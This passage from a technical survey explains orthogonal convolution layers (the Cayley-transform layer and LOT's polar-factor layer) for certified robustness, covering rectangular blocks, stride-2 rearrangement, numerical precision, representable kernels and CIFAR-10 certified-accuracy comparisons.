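where V is a free kernel, ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and g is a single trained number. Gradient descent can then move the layer between these extremes by changing g alone, where it would otherwise have to change thousands of weights together. The same number influences how well conditioned I + A is, since A grows in proportion to g.

### Unequal numbers of channels

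The Cayley transform requires square matrices, but many layers change the number of channels. If a layer has more output channels than input channels, each block is taller than it is wide. Let U be the block's square upper part and V its remaining rows (this V is unrelated to the kernel in the scaling formula). One can add columns of zeros until the block is square, take the Cayley transform, and keep only the first columns of the result, one per input channel. The columns of a unitary matrix are orthonormal, so the kept columns form a semi-orthogonal matrix.

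This would mean inverting a matrix of the larger size, and most of that work is unnecessary. Subtracting the conjugate transpose from the padded block gives a matrix with U − U* at the upper left, −V* at the upper right, V at the lower left and zeros at the lower right. The required columns of (I + A)⁻¹ consist of an upper part X and a lower part Y that satisfy

(I + U − U*)X − V*Y = I and VX + Y = 0.

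The second equation gives Y = −VX. Substituting this into the first leaves (I + B)X = I, where

B = U − U* + V*V.

The matrix I + B is the Schur complement, which is what remains of a system of equations after one group of unknowns has been eliminated. From Q = 2(I + A)⁻¹ − I, the upper part of the result is

(I − B)(I + B)⁻¹

and the lower part is

−2V(I + B)⁻¹.

At each frequency, the layer inverts one matrix whose size is the smaller of the input and output channel counts. For 64 input and 128 output channels, it inverts 64-by-64 matrices instead of 128-by-128 ones, which takes roughly an eighth of the arithmetic.

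The upper part looks like an ordinary Cayley transform, but B is not skew-Hermitian, because V*V equals its own conjugate transpose. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) makes the same remark where it lists this algorithm for ordinary real matrices. The upper part alone therefore shrinks some signals, and the lower part makes up exactly the length that is missing. To verify this, add the squared lengths of the two outputs for an input (I + B)x. Since B + B* = 2V*V,

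‖(I − B)x‖² + 4‖Vx‖² = ‖(I + B)x‖².

With one input and two output channels and real weights u and v, the difference U − U* vanishes and B = v². The result is the column

((1 − v²)/(1 + v²), −2v/(1 + v²)).

For v = 1/2 this is (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1.

If a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the program applies the same procedure to the conjugate transpose of each block and transposes the result back. The rows are then orthonormal.

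### Stride 2 by rearranging pixels

Many networks shrink the image with convolutions of stride 2, whose window moves two pixels at a time. The standard convolution theorem does not cover them, because dropping every other pixel mixes frequencies. For example, the uniform row (1, 1, 1, 1) and the alternating row (1, −1, 1, −1) both become (1, 1) when only the first and third pixels remain.

Trockman and Kolter avoid the problem by rearranging the image first. They split it into squares of 2 by 2 pixels and put the four pixels of each square into four separate channels. An input with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid becomes one with 256 channels on a 16 by 16 grid. The rearrangement only moves numbers around, so it preserves length. They then apply an ordinary semi-orthogonal convolution of stride 1. If the convolution has 128 output channels, its blocks have 128 rows and 256 columns, and it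 reduces 65,536 numbers to 32,768.

In one dimension, the rearrangement turns the row (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) into the channels (x₀, x₂) and (x₁, x₃). Suppose a stride-2 convolution adds the two pixels of each pair and divides by √2, discarding their difference. After the rearrangement, it applies the same operation to the two channels at each position. Its block at both remaining frequencies is the row (1/√2, 1/√2), which has length 1, so the convolution is semi-orthogonal.

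Every stride-2 convolution can take this form. Output i reads pixels at positions 2i + p, which are now in the first channel if p is even and the second if p is odd. In *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework*, Su, Byeon and Huang (2021) split pixels in the same way and proved that the frequency matrices of the rearranged version determine whether a strided convolution is orthogonal. They also wrote that no earlier method had a mechanism for orthogonalizing strided convolutions, which overlooks this use of the Cayley layer.

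### How orthogonal the layer is on a computer

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Trockman and Kolter report that their layer preserves orthogonality to a high degree, even for large convolutions. Small deviations would hardly affect a certificate. If rounding let each of ten layers lengthen a signal by a factor of 1.00001, the network's Lipschitz constant would be about 1.0001, and the certified radius of 0.354 from the first section would shrink by 0.00004. But tests on particular inputs cannot bound the rounding error for every input. A strict certificate would need such a bound or a small safety margin.

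Errors also do not build up during training, because the layer recomputes each Q from the free weights at every step. Some methods for recurrent networks instead multiply the current matrix by a new unitary matrix at every update. Maduranga, Helfrich and Ye (2018), in *Complex Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks using Scaled Cayley Transform*, note that rounding can then gradually destroy orthogonality.

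### The missing eigenvalue

The Cayley transform cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. All eigenvalues of a skew-Hermitian matrix are purely imaginary. The transform keeps the eigenvectors of A and replaces each eigenvalue ia with

(1 − ia)/(1 + ia) = e^(−2i arctan a),

a point on the unit circle. As a increases, the angle 2 arctan a approaches 180 degrees but never reaches it, so −1 is an eigenvalue of Q only in the limit. The table gives the angle for several values of a, the rate at which it still grows, and the condition number that I + A can have if a is its largest eigenvalue in magnitude, leaving out the factor i.

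| a | Angle | Growth per unit of a | Condition number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 114.6° | 1 |
| 1 | 90° | 57.3° | 1.4 |
| 10 | 168.6° | 1.1° | 10 |
| 447 | 179.7° | 0.0006° | 447 |

The last row comes from an example by Helfrich and colleagues, who calculated that A needs an entry of about 447 to produce a rotation of the plane with eigenvalues close to −0.99999. They expected gradient descent to learn such a matrix very slowly, if at all. This is because both factors I + Q in the formula for dQ nearly vanish in the directions where Q is close to −1. At a = 447, a step in a turns the eigenvalue 200,000 times less than the same step at a = 0.

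The gap is wider for real matrices. The nonzero eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix come in pairs ia and −ia, and their transforms multiply to 1. The product of the eigenvalues of Q, which is its determinant, is therefore always +1, as Gallier (2018) points out in *Remarks on the Cayley Representation of Orthogonal Matrices*. Because the determinant is continuous, no sequence of Cayley transforms converges to an orthogonal matrix with determinant −1, such as the matrix that swaps two channels. The closest substitute is a quarter turn, which swaps the channels but also reverses the sign of one.

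In a convolutional layer, real blocks occur only at the frequencies that are their own opposites, but they are enough to exclude one of the simplest orthogonal convolutions, a shift by one pixel. If the number of pixels is even, the wave with the highest frequency alternates between +1 and −1, so the shift multiplies it by −1. The Cayley transform cannot produce this response, so no Cayley layer is equal to the shift. On a 32 by 32 grid, a vertical shift of all channels has the block −I at 32 of the 1,024 frequencies.

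How close a Cayley layer can come to the shift depends on the number of channels. With a single channel, the highest-frequency block of A is a real skew-symmetric matrix with one entry, so that entry is zero. Q is then 1 whatever the weights are, and the layer returns the alternating row unchanged, whereas the shift flips its sign. On four pixels, the shift has the kernel (0, 1, 0, 0), and the nearest kernel that a Cayley layer can produce is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −1/2). The layer can't get arbitrarily close to the shift with any odd number of channels, because −I then has determinant −1 and Q at this frequency always has determinant 1. With an even number, the layer can turn pairs of channels by almost 180 degrees and get as close to −I as it likes, but this requires ever larger entries in A.

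On a circle with an odd number of pixels, no wave has a response of exactly −1, so a wide enough kernel can produce the shift. The kernel still needs large weights. For 33 pixels, the largest eigenvalue of A is about 21i.

In Li and colleagues' BCOP construction, a step whose projector P is zero shifts every channel by one pixel. BCOP excludes this step, however, because it fixes the ranks of its projectors.

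### A diagonal of plus and minus ones

For this gap, Trockman and Kolter refer to a remedy from recurrent networks, which multiplies the Cayley transform by a fixed diagonal matrix D whose entries are all +1 or −1:

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ D.

The remedy works fully for a single matrix. By a theorem that Helfrich and colleagues take from William Kahan, every orthogonal matrix has this form, and with suitable signs no entry of A exceeds 1 in magnitude. For example, the plain transform cannot produce −I, but this form gives it when D = −I and A = 0.

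Suitable signs are also fairly easy to find. *A Constructive Cayley Representation of Orthogonal Matrices and Applications to Optimization* (Biborski, 2026) gives an algorithm that chooses them one at a time, for a matrix U with real or complex entries, so that U + D is invertible and DU therefore lacks the eigenvalue −1. The algorithm starts with the upper left entry u. Since u + 1 and u − 1 are a distance of 2 apart, at least one of them has magnitude 1 or more, and the algorithm picks the sign that gives it. It then subtracts multiples of the first row from the others to clear the rest of the first column, and repeats these steps on the smaller matrix that remains. The determinant of U + D is a product of numbers with magnitude at least 1, so it cannot be zero. The number of operations grows with the cube of the matrix size, as it does for computing an inverse.

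The algorithm does not guarantee that A is small. Biborski bounds the eigenvalues of A by 1 + 2ⁿ for an n-by-n orthogonal matrix, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ for 64 channels. It is an open question whether an equally fast algorithm can find the signs that keep all entries of A below 1.

A convolution has to use the same D at every frequency, and no single D can represent the shift, whatever the number of channels. At frequency 0, the shift leaves a uniform image unchanged, so its block is I. The Cayley factor there would have to equal D, since D is its own inverse. A Cayley factor cannot have −1 as an eigenvalue, so D must be I. At the highest frequency the block is −I, so with D = I the Cayley factor would have to be −I, which is impossible for the same reason.

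The Cayley transform can represent the shift if the signs vary with the frequency, with D = I where the shift changes the wave's phase by at most 90 degrees and D = −I elsewhere. On four pixels, the responses of the shift are 1, −i, −1 and i. The signs 1, 1, −1 and 1, with A equal to 0, i, 0 and −i, reproduce these responses exactly, and no value of A exceeds 1 in magnitude.

The difficulty is choosing these signs, which gradient descent cannot adjust because a sign can't change gradually. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 514 independent blocks and would need 32,896 signs. Helfrich and colleagues needed just one diagonal and chose the number of negative entries by hand for each task. In one of their tests, a network had to reproduce ten symbols that it had read 1,000 or 2,000 steps earlier. It did best with half of its 190 signs negative, which spread the initial eigenvalues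 evenly around the unit circle. So the choice can matter in a recurrent network, which applies its matrix thousands of times, but the result does not carry over directly to an image classifier, which applies each layer once.

Maduranga and colleagues replaced the signs with complex numbers e^(iθ), so that gradient descent can train the angles θ. But in a convolution with a real kernel, opposite frequencies would need opposite angles. At a frequency that is its own opposite, e^(iθ) would have to be real, so it would still have to be chosen as +1 or −1 at exactly the blocks where the determinant is fixed at +1.

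Another option is to replace the Cayley transform with the matrix exponential, which turns an eigenvalue ia into e^(ia) and reaches −1 at a = π. The exponential of a real skew-symmetric matrix always has determinant +1, so it reaches every rotation but, like the Cayley transform, cannot exchange two channels. Su and colleagues compared three ways to produce the orthogonal matrices inside their own layer. They chose the exponential because they considered it the only one that is exact and reaches every orthogonal matrix, which overstates its reach for real matrices.

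### How much of the space the layer covers

The set of orthogonal convolutions with small kernels has many disconnected pieces, which is why BCOP has to fix its ranks. The Cayley layer avoids this problem because it stays orthogonal along the straight line between any two sets of weights. Part of the reason is that its resulting kernels can be as large as the image. *projUNN* (2022), which proposes a different way to train unitary matrices, proves that unitary convolutions with full-size kernels form a single connected set.

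That theorem allows complex kernels. With real kernels on a 32 by 32 grid, each of the four real blocks has determinant +1 or −1, and a continuous change cannot switch the sign. The orthogonal convolutions therefore form 16 separate pieces. A Cayley layer stays in the piece where all four determinants are +1. If its trained kernel were as large as the image, the layer could come arbitrarily close to every convolution in that piece.

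In practice the trained kernel is small, which restricts the layer much more than the missing eigenvalue does. With 64 channels, the orthogonal convolutions on this grid form a space of about 2.1 million dimensions, while a 3-by-3 kernel has 36,864 weights. This may not be a disadvantage, since small kernels are much of the reason ordinary convolutions work well.

Stacking layers can recover some of the transformations that a single layer can't represent. Gallier cites a result of Hermann Weyl that every rotation matrix is the product of two Cayley transforms. For example, two quarter turns make a half turn, which one transform can approach but not reach. A product of matrices with determinant +1 also has determinant +1, so stacking layers alone never yields the one-pixel shift of a single channel. The networks that Trockman and Kolter built from these layers nevertheless achieved higher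 certified accuracy than earlier deterministic methods.

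## 2022: the inverse square root applied at each frequency

In *LOT*, Xu, Li and Li (2022) proposed a second orthogonal layer that works in the Fourier domain. They regarded Skew Orthogonal Convolution (SOC) as the best existing orthogonal layer. SOC subtracts the transposed kernel from a trained kernel to get a skew-symmetric convolution A, then applies the exponential I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … to the image. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and SOC approximates it with 6 terms during training and 12 afterwards.

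Xu and colleagues objected that small parameters pull the SOC layer toward the identity, since the series is close to I when A is small. Initial weights are usually small, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrinks them further, and SOC rescales its kernel so that the series converges quickly. For a 3-by-3 kernel, according to *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, this rescaling limits the largest singular value of A to 2.1, and in the trained networks it stayed below 1.8. An eigenvalue ia of A becomes e^(ia), so the angle of each eigenvalue of a SOC layer is at most 2.1 radians, or about 120 degrees, in either direction. The Cayley layer also approaches the identity when its weights are small, but gradient descent can correct this by adjusting a single number, the trained scale g.

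### The polar factor

Let V be the frequency block of the trained kernel at some frequency, and suppose for now that it is square and invertible. LOT replaces it with

W = (VV*)^(−1/2) V.

The matrix VV* equals its own conjugate transpose and has only positive eigenvalues. Its inverse square root H has the same eigenvectors, with 1/√λ in place of each eigenvalue λ. H also equals its own conjugate transpose and commutes with VV*, so

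WW* = H VV* H = H² VV* = I.

Since W is square, it is unitary.

Write the block's singular value decomposition as V = UΣR*, where U and R are unitary and Σ is the diagonal matrix of singular values. Then VV* = UΣ²U*, its inverse square root is UΣ⁻¹U*, and the formula gives W = UR*. LOT therefore keeps the block's singular vectors and sets every singular value to 1, whereas the clipping of Sedghi and colleagues lowers only the large singular values.

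Mathematicians call W the polar factor of V, by analogy with the polar form of a complex number. A nonzero complex number z is the product of its length |z| and z/|z|, which lies on the unit circle. Similarly, V = PW, where P = (VV*)^(1/2) does all the stretching and W preserves length. With a single channel, W = V/|V|.

No unitary matrix is nearer to V than W, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. *projUNN* proves this and uses the map from V to W to make a matrix unitary again after a gradient step. LOT instead makes the map part of the layer, so training adjusts V freely and differentiates through the formula. The nearest orthogonal matrix to the whole layer is also a circular convolution, because taking the polar factor of F*DF replaces each block of D with its own polar factor and leaves F* and F unchanged. *Convolutional Proximal Neural Networks and Plug-and-Play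 Algorithms* (2020) had already proved a similar result for matrices made of circulant blocks, which describe circular convolutions in one dimension. Conjugate blocks have conjugate polar factors, so the resulting kernel is real.

Multiplying V by a positive number α changes nothing, since

(α²VV*)^(−1/2) αV = (1/α)(VV*)^(−1/2) αV = W.

(A negative α reverses the sign of W.) The objection to SOC does not apply here, because shrinking the weights does not move the layer toward the identity. Their size still affects training. If V is half as large, the same change in V alters W twice as much, and the gradient is also twice as large. A step of plain gradient descent then changes W four times as much, so weight decay acts on LOT like a rising learning rate.

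LOT discards more than the scale. Every matrix PW with a positive definite P has the same polar factor W, so half of the real numbers that describe an invertible block have no effect. The Cayley layer also discards half, the part of the block that equals its own conjugate transpose.

### A forerunner that normalizes each channel

*Convolutional Normalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) had used the formula a year earlier in a method for ordinary networks. It starts with a layer that has one input and one output channel and multiplies the layer's circulant matrix C by (CCᵀ)^(−1/2). In the Fourier domain, this divides the response at each frequency by its magnitude, exactly as LOT does with one channel.

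The two methods differ when there are several channels. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid matrix inverses, so they treated each output channel separately. They divided each row of a frequency block by its length but did not make the rows perpendicular. A 2-by-2 block filled with ones becomes a block filled with 1/√2, whose singular values are √2 and 0. A layer with this block still stretches some signals by 41% and erases others. Liu and colleagues proved only that the Lipschitz constant of a layer normalized this way is at most the square root of the number of output channels, or 8 for 64 channels. They also allowed a trained convolution after the normalization, which can undo the normalization's effect.

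Convolutional Normalization anticipated LOT's formula but does not guarantee orthogonality. Liu and colleagues left normalizing the whole layer to future work, and LOT does this by using a matrix inverse square root instead of dividing each row by its norm.

### Newton's iteration

LOT finds the inverse square root by repeated matrix multiplication, which is easy to differentiate and needs no eigenvalues. Let A now stand for VV*. The iteration starts with Y₀ = A and Z₀ = I and updates both matrices together:

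Y_(k+1) = ½ Y_k (3I − Z_k Y_k)

Z_(k+1) = ½ (3I − Z_k Y_k) Z_k

Z approaches A^(−1/2) and Y approaches A^(1/2). After k steps, the layer uses Z_k V as its approximation of W.

The convergence proof requires the eigenvalues of A to lie between 0 and 2. LOT ensures this by dividing V by √‖VV*‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The fourth powers of the rescaled V's singular values then add up to 1, so no singular value exceeds 1. The division does not change W, because W does not depend on the scale of V.

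Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Controllable Orthogonalization in Training DNNs*, had used an equivalent iteration on a real weight matrix, which for a convolution was the reshaped kernel. As with RKO, this does not make the convolution itself orthogonal. LOT does make it orthogonal, by applying the iteration to the frequency blocks. Huang and colleagues also rescaled slightly differently, dividing by the length of the whole matrix so that the squares of the singular values add up to 1. If 64 singular values are equal, they start at 0.125 with that rescaling and at 0.354 with LOT's, so LOT needs two or three fewer steps.

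One can follow the iteration one singular value at a time, because Y and Z always have the same eigenvectors as A. Let σ be a singular value of the rescaled block and z the corresponding eigenvalue of Z. The eigenvalue of Y is then zσ², and each step replaces z with z(3 − z²σ²)/2. The layer's own singular value is s = zσ. Multiplying both sides by σ gives the rule

s → s(3 − s²)/2.

It starts at s = σ because Z₀ is the identity. A singular value of 0.1 develops as follows.

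| Step | Singular value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.659 |
| 6 | 0.845 |
| 7 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.998 |
| 9 | 0.999996 |
| 10 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

While s is small, each step increases it by about half. Near 1, each step roughly squares the remaining gap.

### Stopping early

Xu and colleagues run ten steps, so the layer never reaches the polar factor exactly. For a certificate, the direction of the error matters. Subtracting the new value from 1 and factoring gives

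1 − s(3 − s²)/2 = ½ (1 − s)² (2 + s).

The right side is never negative for a positive s, so no step can produce a singular value above 1. The rescaling ensures that none starts above 1. In exact arithmetic, the layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 after any number of steps.

Stopping early leaves the convolution only approximately orthogonal. Ten steps multiply a singular value by at most 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A singular value that starts at 0.01 reaches only 0.53, and one that starts at 0.001 stays below 0.06. Signals and gradients in these directions shrink, which can hinder training and reduce margins, but the certificate remains valid.

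The theorem that Xu and colleagues prove about the finite iteration is weaker than this. Its bound on the largest singular value after k steps is

1 + κ (1 − √(1 − q)), with q = ‖I − A‖^(2^k),

where ‖I − A‖ is the largest singular value of I − A, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of V. For a block with singular values 1 and 0.1, the theorem allows 1.0002 after ten steps. If the smaller value is 0.01, it allows about 70, which would make a certificate worthless. The stronger bound follows from a lemma in their own proof. It considers the eigenvalues of A^(1/2)Z_k, which are the singular values of Z_kV, and shows along the way that they do not exceed 1 after the first step. The theorem then uses only the fact that they are positive.

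Xu and colleagues also checked the iteration numerically on LipConvnet-20, a 20-layer network from the family introduced with SOC. The largest singular value of every LOT layer stayed below 1 at each step and was above 0.9999 after eight steps. Both results follow from the algebra, whatever weights the network has learned. If the fourth powers of n singular values add up to 1, the largest is at least n^(−1/4). The widest layer of this network has blocks with up to 1,024 nonzero singular values, so the largest is at least 0.177, and eight steps raise 0.177 to within 10⁻⁷ of 1. The measurement is a useful test of the program, but it does not cover the smallest singular values, which determine how close the layers are to orthogonal.

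### Precision and evaluation

Xu and colleagues found that the iteration sometimes became unstable when they ran many steps with 32-bit numbers. A likely cause is rounding error in VV*, whose eigenvalues are the squares of V's singular values. If V has singular values of 1 and 0.0001, the eigenvalues of VV* are 1 and 0.00000001, and 32-bit numbers have too few digits to keep the small one accurate next to the large one. Rounding can even make it slightly negative. For a negative eigenvalue, the factor (3I − ZY)/2 is greater than 1.5 and keeps growing, so Z doesn't converge. An error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ does little harm in ten steps but makes Z extremely large after about twenty.

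The weights are fixed after training, so LOT needs to compute each W only once. Xu and colleagues do this with 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, and then convert the result to 32 bits. The conversion can raise a singular value slightly above 1, so a strict certificate needs the same small safety margin as one for a Cayley network.

They presented this single computation as another advantage over SOC, which applies its kernel to every image many times to add up the series. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, avoids this repetition by multiplying out SOC's series into one explicit kernel, which a network can then apply once per image. However, with 12 terms, a 3-by-3 kernel grows to 23 by 23, and common software is fast mainly for small kernels, so the gain in practice is limited, according to the library's documentation.

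### Unequal numbers of channels

If a layer has fewer output than input channels, VV* is usually invertible, and the formula gives orthonormal rows without any change. With more output than input channels, VV* always has some eigenvalues equal to zero, so its inverse square root does not exist. The iteration works nevertheless. One can write its steps without Y and Z as

W_(k+1) = ½ (3I − W_k W_k*) W_k,

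starting from the rescaled V, and this rule acts only on the singular values that V has. In the directions that V never reaches, Z grows by half at every step, but multiplying Z by V removes this growth. The result has orthonormal columns if V has full rank. With 32-bit numbers, rounding can turn the zero eigenvalues negative, so these layers are especially exposed to the instability. The equivalent formula V(V*V)^(−1/2) avoids this source of trouble and needs only matrices of the smaller size.

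LOT therefore does not need the extra channels that SOC adds or the Schur complement used in the Cayley layer. For one input and two output channels with real weights u and v, LOT divides the column (u, v) by its length, so (1, 1/2) becomes (0.894, 0.447). The Cayley layer does not use u and turns the same column into (0.6, −0.8). For stride 2, LOT rearranges the pixels as the Cayley layer does.

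### The example on four pixels

LOT divides each response of the kernel (1, 1/2, 0, 0) by its magnitude, which gives 1, 0.894 − 0.447i, 1 and 0.894 + 0.447i. With only one channel, the initial rescaling already does this, and Newton's iteration has nothing left to correct. Transforming the responses back gives the kernel

(0.947, 0.224, 0.053, −0.224).

The inverse square root gives a kernel whose squared weights add up to 1 and which is perpendicular to its own shifts. It is also the orthogonal kernel nearest to the original, at a distance of 0.36. The Cayley layer's kernel, (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2), is at a distance of 1.32. This larger distance makes the effect of the trained weights harder to read from the kernel, but it isn't a defect in itself, since training can choose other starting weights.

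Like the Cayley kernel, the new kernel covers the whole circle. On a long circle, the same starting weights give a weight of 0.934 at the pixel itself and magnitudes of 0.259 and 0.225 at its two neighbors. At a distance of two pixels, the magnitudes are 0.033 and 0.083, and they fall by more than half with each further pixel.

### Why the loss surface is rough

LOT's main weakness appears when V is singular or close to it. With one channel, W = V/|V| is undefined at V = 0, and near 0 a tiny change in V can move W to any point on the unit circle.

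Differentiating V = PW shows the same effect for a matrix. Suppose V changes by dV, and let Ω = dW W*. Because W stays unitary, Ω is skew-Hermitian. Multiplying dV = dP W + P dW by W* from the right gives

dV W* = dP + PΩ.

Subtracting the conjugate transpose of each side removes dP and leaves

dV W* − W dV* = PΩ + ΩP.

In the eigenbasis of P, the (i, j) entry of the right side is (sᵢ + sⱼ)Ωᵢⱼ, where sᵢ and sⱼ are singular values of V. Finding the change in W requires dividing by this sum, so a small change in a complex block can change W by up to 1/s_min times as much, where s_min is the smallest singular value.

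The Cayley map has no such steep places, because its derivative is never larger than 4. The first step, A = V − V*, at most doubles the size of a change. The second step, from A to Q, satisfies dQ = −½(I + Q) dA (I + Q) and at most doubles the change again, because I + Q stretches no vector by more than a factor of 2. The map's drawback is the slow learning near the eigenvalue −1.

Nearly singular blocks are common in randomly initialized layers. In a random complex 64-by-64 matrix, the largest singular value is usually more than 100 times the smallest, and a layer has hundreds of such blocks. Ten steps of the iteration typically raise a block's smallest singular value to only about 0.2.

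Xu and colleagues found that LOT networks without residual connections were hard to train, particularly deep ones. They plotted the loss along two random directions in weight space, and the surface was very rough for LOT but smooth for SOC. The plots don't show why the LOT surface is rough, but the steepness near singular blocks would produce this kind of roughness.

To make training easier, layers with equal numbers of input and output channels start from the identity kernel, and only layers that change the number of channels start from a random one. All singular values of an identity block equal 1, so the block is far from singular at first. A change to the block can make it singular only if the change's largest singular value is at least 1.

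Intermediate layers also average their input with their output, as in y = ½x + ½f(x). This keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1 and makes the loss surface much smoother, but it gives up some of the orthogonality that the formula provides. If f is an orthogonal convolution with an eigenvalue e^(iθ), the average has the eigenvalue (1 + e^(iθ))/2, whose magnitude is |cos(θ/2)|. A quarter turn shrinks the corresponding part of the signal to 71% of its length, and a half turn erases it, so averaging a one-pixel shift with its input would erase the alternating row.

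Both remedies bring back the bias toward the identity that Xu and colleagues had criticized in SOC. The same researchers also suggested that SOC is smooth because its series begins with I + A, which has the form of a residual connection. So the bias restricts the layer, but it also seems to be part of what makes SOC easy to train.

### Which orthogonal convolutions LOT can reach

On a grid with an even number of pixels in each direction, the orthogonal circular convolutions form 16 separate families, which differ in the signs of the determinants of their four real blocks. The Cayley layer stays in the family where all four determinants are +1, and so would an exponential computed at each frequency. LOT can represent members of all 16 families, because the polar factor of a real block has a determinant of the same sign as the block's. For instance, LOT represents the one-pixel shift exactly,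 because the kernel (0, 1, 0, 0) is already orthogonal and LOT leaves it unchanged.

Moving from one family to another is harder. The determinant of a real block has to pass through zero to change sign, and at zero the block is singular. Consider the kernel (1 − t, t, 0, 0), which leads from the identity at t = 0 to the shift at t = 1. Its response at the highest frequency is 1 − 2t. As t increases past 1/2, this response changes sign, and the LOT kernel jumps from about

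(0.854, 0.354, 0.146, −0.354) to (0.354, 0.854, −0.354, 0.146).

Every other path also has such a jump, because a real number cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. At the other frequencies the blocks are complex, so a path can in principle go around the singular ones.

With several channels, using a finite number of Newton steps weakens the barrier. A rescaled block can pass smoothly through a singular matrix while some of its singular values remain large. As it does, the affected singular value of the layer falls to zero and rises again. The layer stays 1-Lipschitz but is temporarily far from orthogonal, and it passes on almost no signal in that direction. Gradient descent may therefore cross the barrier, but it is unlikely to if the loss rises on the way.

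Starting at the identity places the layer in the family where all four determinants are +1, which is the Cayley layer's family. Layers that change the number of channels start at random, but real semi-orthogonal matrices of a given rectangular shape form a single connected set, so the determinants create no barrier there. A trained LOT network might therefore never use the additional families.

Xu and colleagues claim that LOT can model any orthogonal kernel, since the formula leaves an orthogonal V unchanged. This is true of every orthogonal circular convolution if V can be as large as the image. In the networks they trained, however, V is a small k by k kernel. LOT can then produce every orthogonal kernel that fits in this window, including those that a single BCOP layer of Li and colleagues cannot represent. It can also produce many orthogonal kernels as large as the image, but not all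 of them.

LOT cannot turn two neighboring weights a and b into the Cayley kernel from the running example, (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The Cayley kernel's responses are 1, i, 1 and −i, while those of (a, b, 0, 0) are a + b, a − bi, a − b and a + bi. For LOT to turn the second set into the first, a + b and a − b must both be positive, so a must be positive. But a − bi must also be a positive multiple of i, so a must be zero.

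An orthogonal convolution of one channel on four pixels has a response of 1 or −1 at frequencies 0 and 2. Its response at frequency 1 can be any point on the unit circle, and this also determines the response at frequency 3. The possible convolutions therefore form four circles. With these two weights, the Cayley layer covers one circle except for a single point, and LOT covers a quarter of each of the four, without the endpoints. For example, when a is larger than |b|, LOT stays on the Cayley layer's circle, and the angle of a − bi lies between −45 and 45 degrees.

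Muon, an optimizer for neural networks, replaces each update of a weight matrix with an approximate polar factor, usually computed with a similar iteration. In *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective*, Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2026) wanted to do the same for convolutions, but point out that the polar factor generally does not fit into the original kernel. Each step of the iteration multiplies three kernels, so a 3-by-3 kernel grows to 7 by 7, then 19 by 19, then 55 by 55, which is larger than a CIFAR-10 image. They crop the kernel back to its original size after each step to approach a small orthogonal kernel, but this changes the original update more.

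Because LOT does not crop, it needs the Fourier transform and its kernel is as large as the grid. As in the Cayley layer, the small number of trained weights still limits how many such kernels it can produce.

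## 2021 to 2022: certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The Cayley layer set a record for certified accuracy among deterministic methods in 2021, and LOT set a higher one in 2022. In between, researchers also changed the networks, losses and training procedures. Several of these changes affected certified accuracy more than swapping one orthogonal layer for another did.

### The Cayley layer in KWLarge

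Trockman and Kolter ran their main test on KWLarge, the small convolutional network in which Li and colleagues had tested BCOP. They built one version with Cayley layers and others with rival layers, and trained each version five times. All versions used MaxMin activations, the Adam optimizer, and a hinge loss that penalizes margins below 0.71. For each kind of layer, they tried five learning rates and kept the one with the best test accuracy. Choosing on the test set slightly inflates all the results but doesn't favor a particular layer.

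The network received images with color values between 0 and 1. Most classifiers first divide these values by their standard deviation, which on CIFAR-10 stretches all distances by a factor of about 4.1 and shrinks the certified radius accordingly. In a separate test with this normalization, the Cayley network classified 79.87% of the images correctly, but its certified accuracy was 38.67%.

The table gives the results without normalization, in percent. The attack column gives the share of images the network still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with perturbations of length up to 36/255.

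| Layer | Clean accuracy | After attack | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 75.33 | 65.13 | 59.16 |
| BCOP | 75.11 | 64.62 | 58.29 |
| RKO | 74.47 | 66.10 | 57.50 |
| Cayley, Lipschitz bound 0.85 | 74.35 | 65.00 | 59.99 |

Spectral normalization reached a certified accuracy of 55.71%. The Cayley layer led BCOP by 0.87 points, or 87 of the 10,000 test images. Its five runs had a standard deviation of 0.36 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead if the BCOP runs varied about as much. But the lead is small compared with the effect of training. Li and colleagues had reported a clean accuracy of 72.2% for BCOP on their larger network, three points lower than in this rerun, though the certified accuracy was the same.

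The Cayley network also used the Cayley transform in its fully connected layers, where the BCOP and RKO networks used an older iterative method. To test whether this mattered, Trockman and Kolter put the Cayley transform into both the convolutions and the fully connected layers of the BCOP and RKO networks. Certified accuracy was 57.94% for BCOP and 57.48% for RKO, no better than before. The Cayley network's lead therefore seems to come from how the Cayley layer builds its convolutions.

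RKO networks withstood the attacks better than Cayley networks, although fewer of their images had certificates. Trockman and Kolter searched near the test images for the steepest change in the scores and found local Lipschitz constants of about 0.74 for the Cayley networks and 0.67 for the RKO networks. The certificates use a constant of 1, so they understate the safe distance for both, and more so for RKO. The share of images on which an RKO network is truly robust is between 57.50% and 66.10%.

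### Control of the Lipschitz constant, or orthogonality?

Some changes to a network raise its certified accuracy but lower its clean accuracy, so Trockman and Kolter counted one layer as better than another only if it improved both. To compare the Cayley layer with RKO at equal clean accuracy, they multiplied each of the network's m layers by 0.85^(1/m), which lowered the network's Lipschitz bound to 0.85.

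Doing this to a finished network would not change any certificate, but it can affect training. If the loss still requires a margin of 0.71, a network whose scores are 15% smaller has to separate the classes as widely as an unscaled network would for a margin of 0.83. The Cayley network lost one point of clean accuracy and gained 0.8 points of certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy was then about the same as RKO's, and its certified accuracy was 2.5 points higher.

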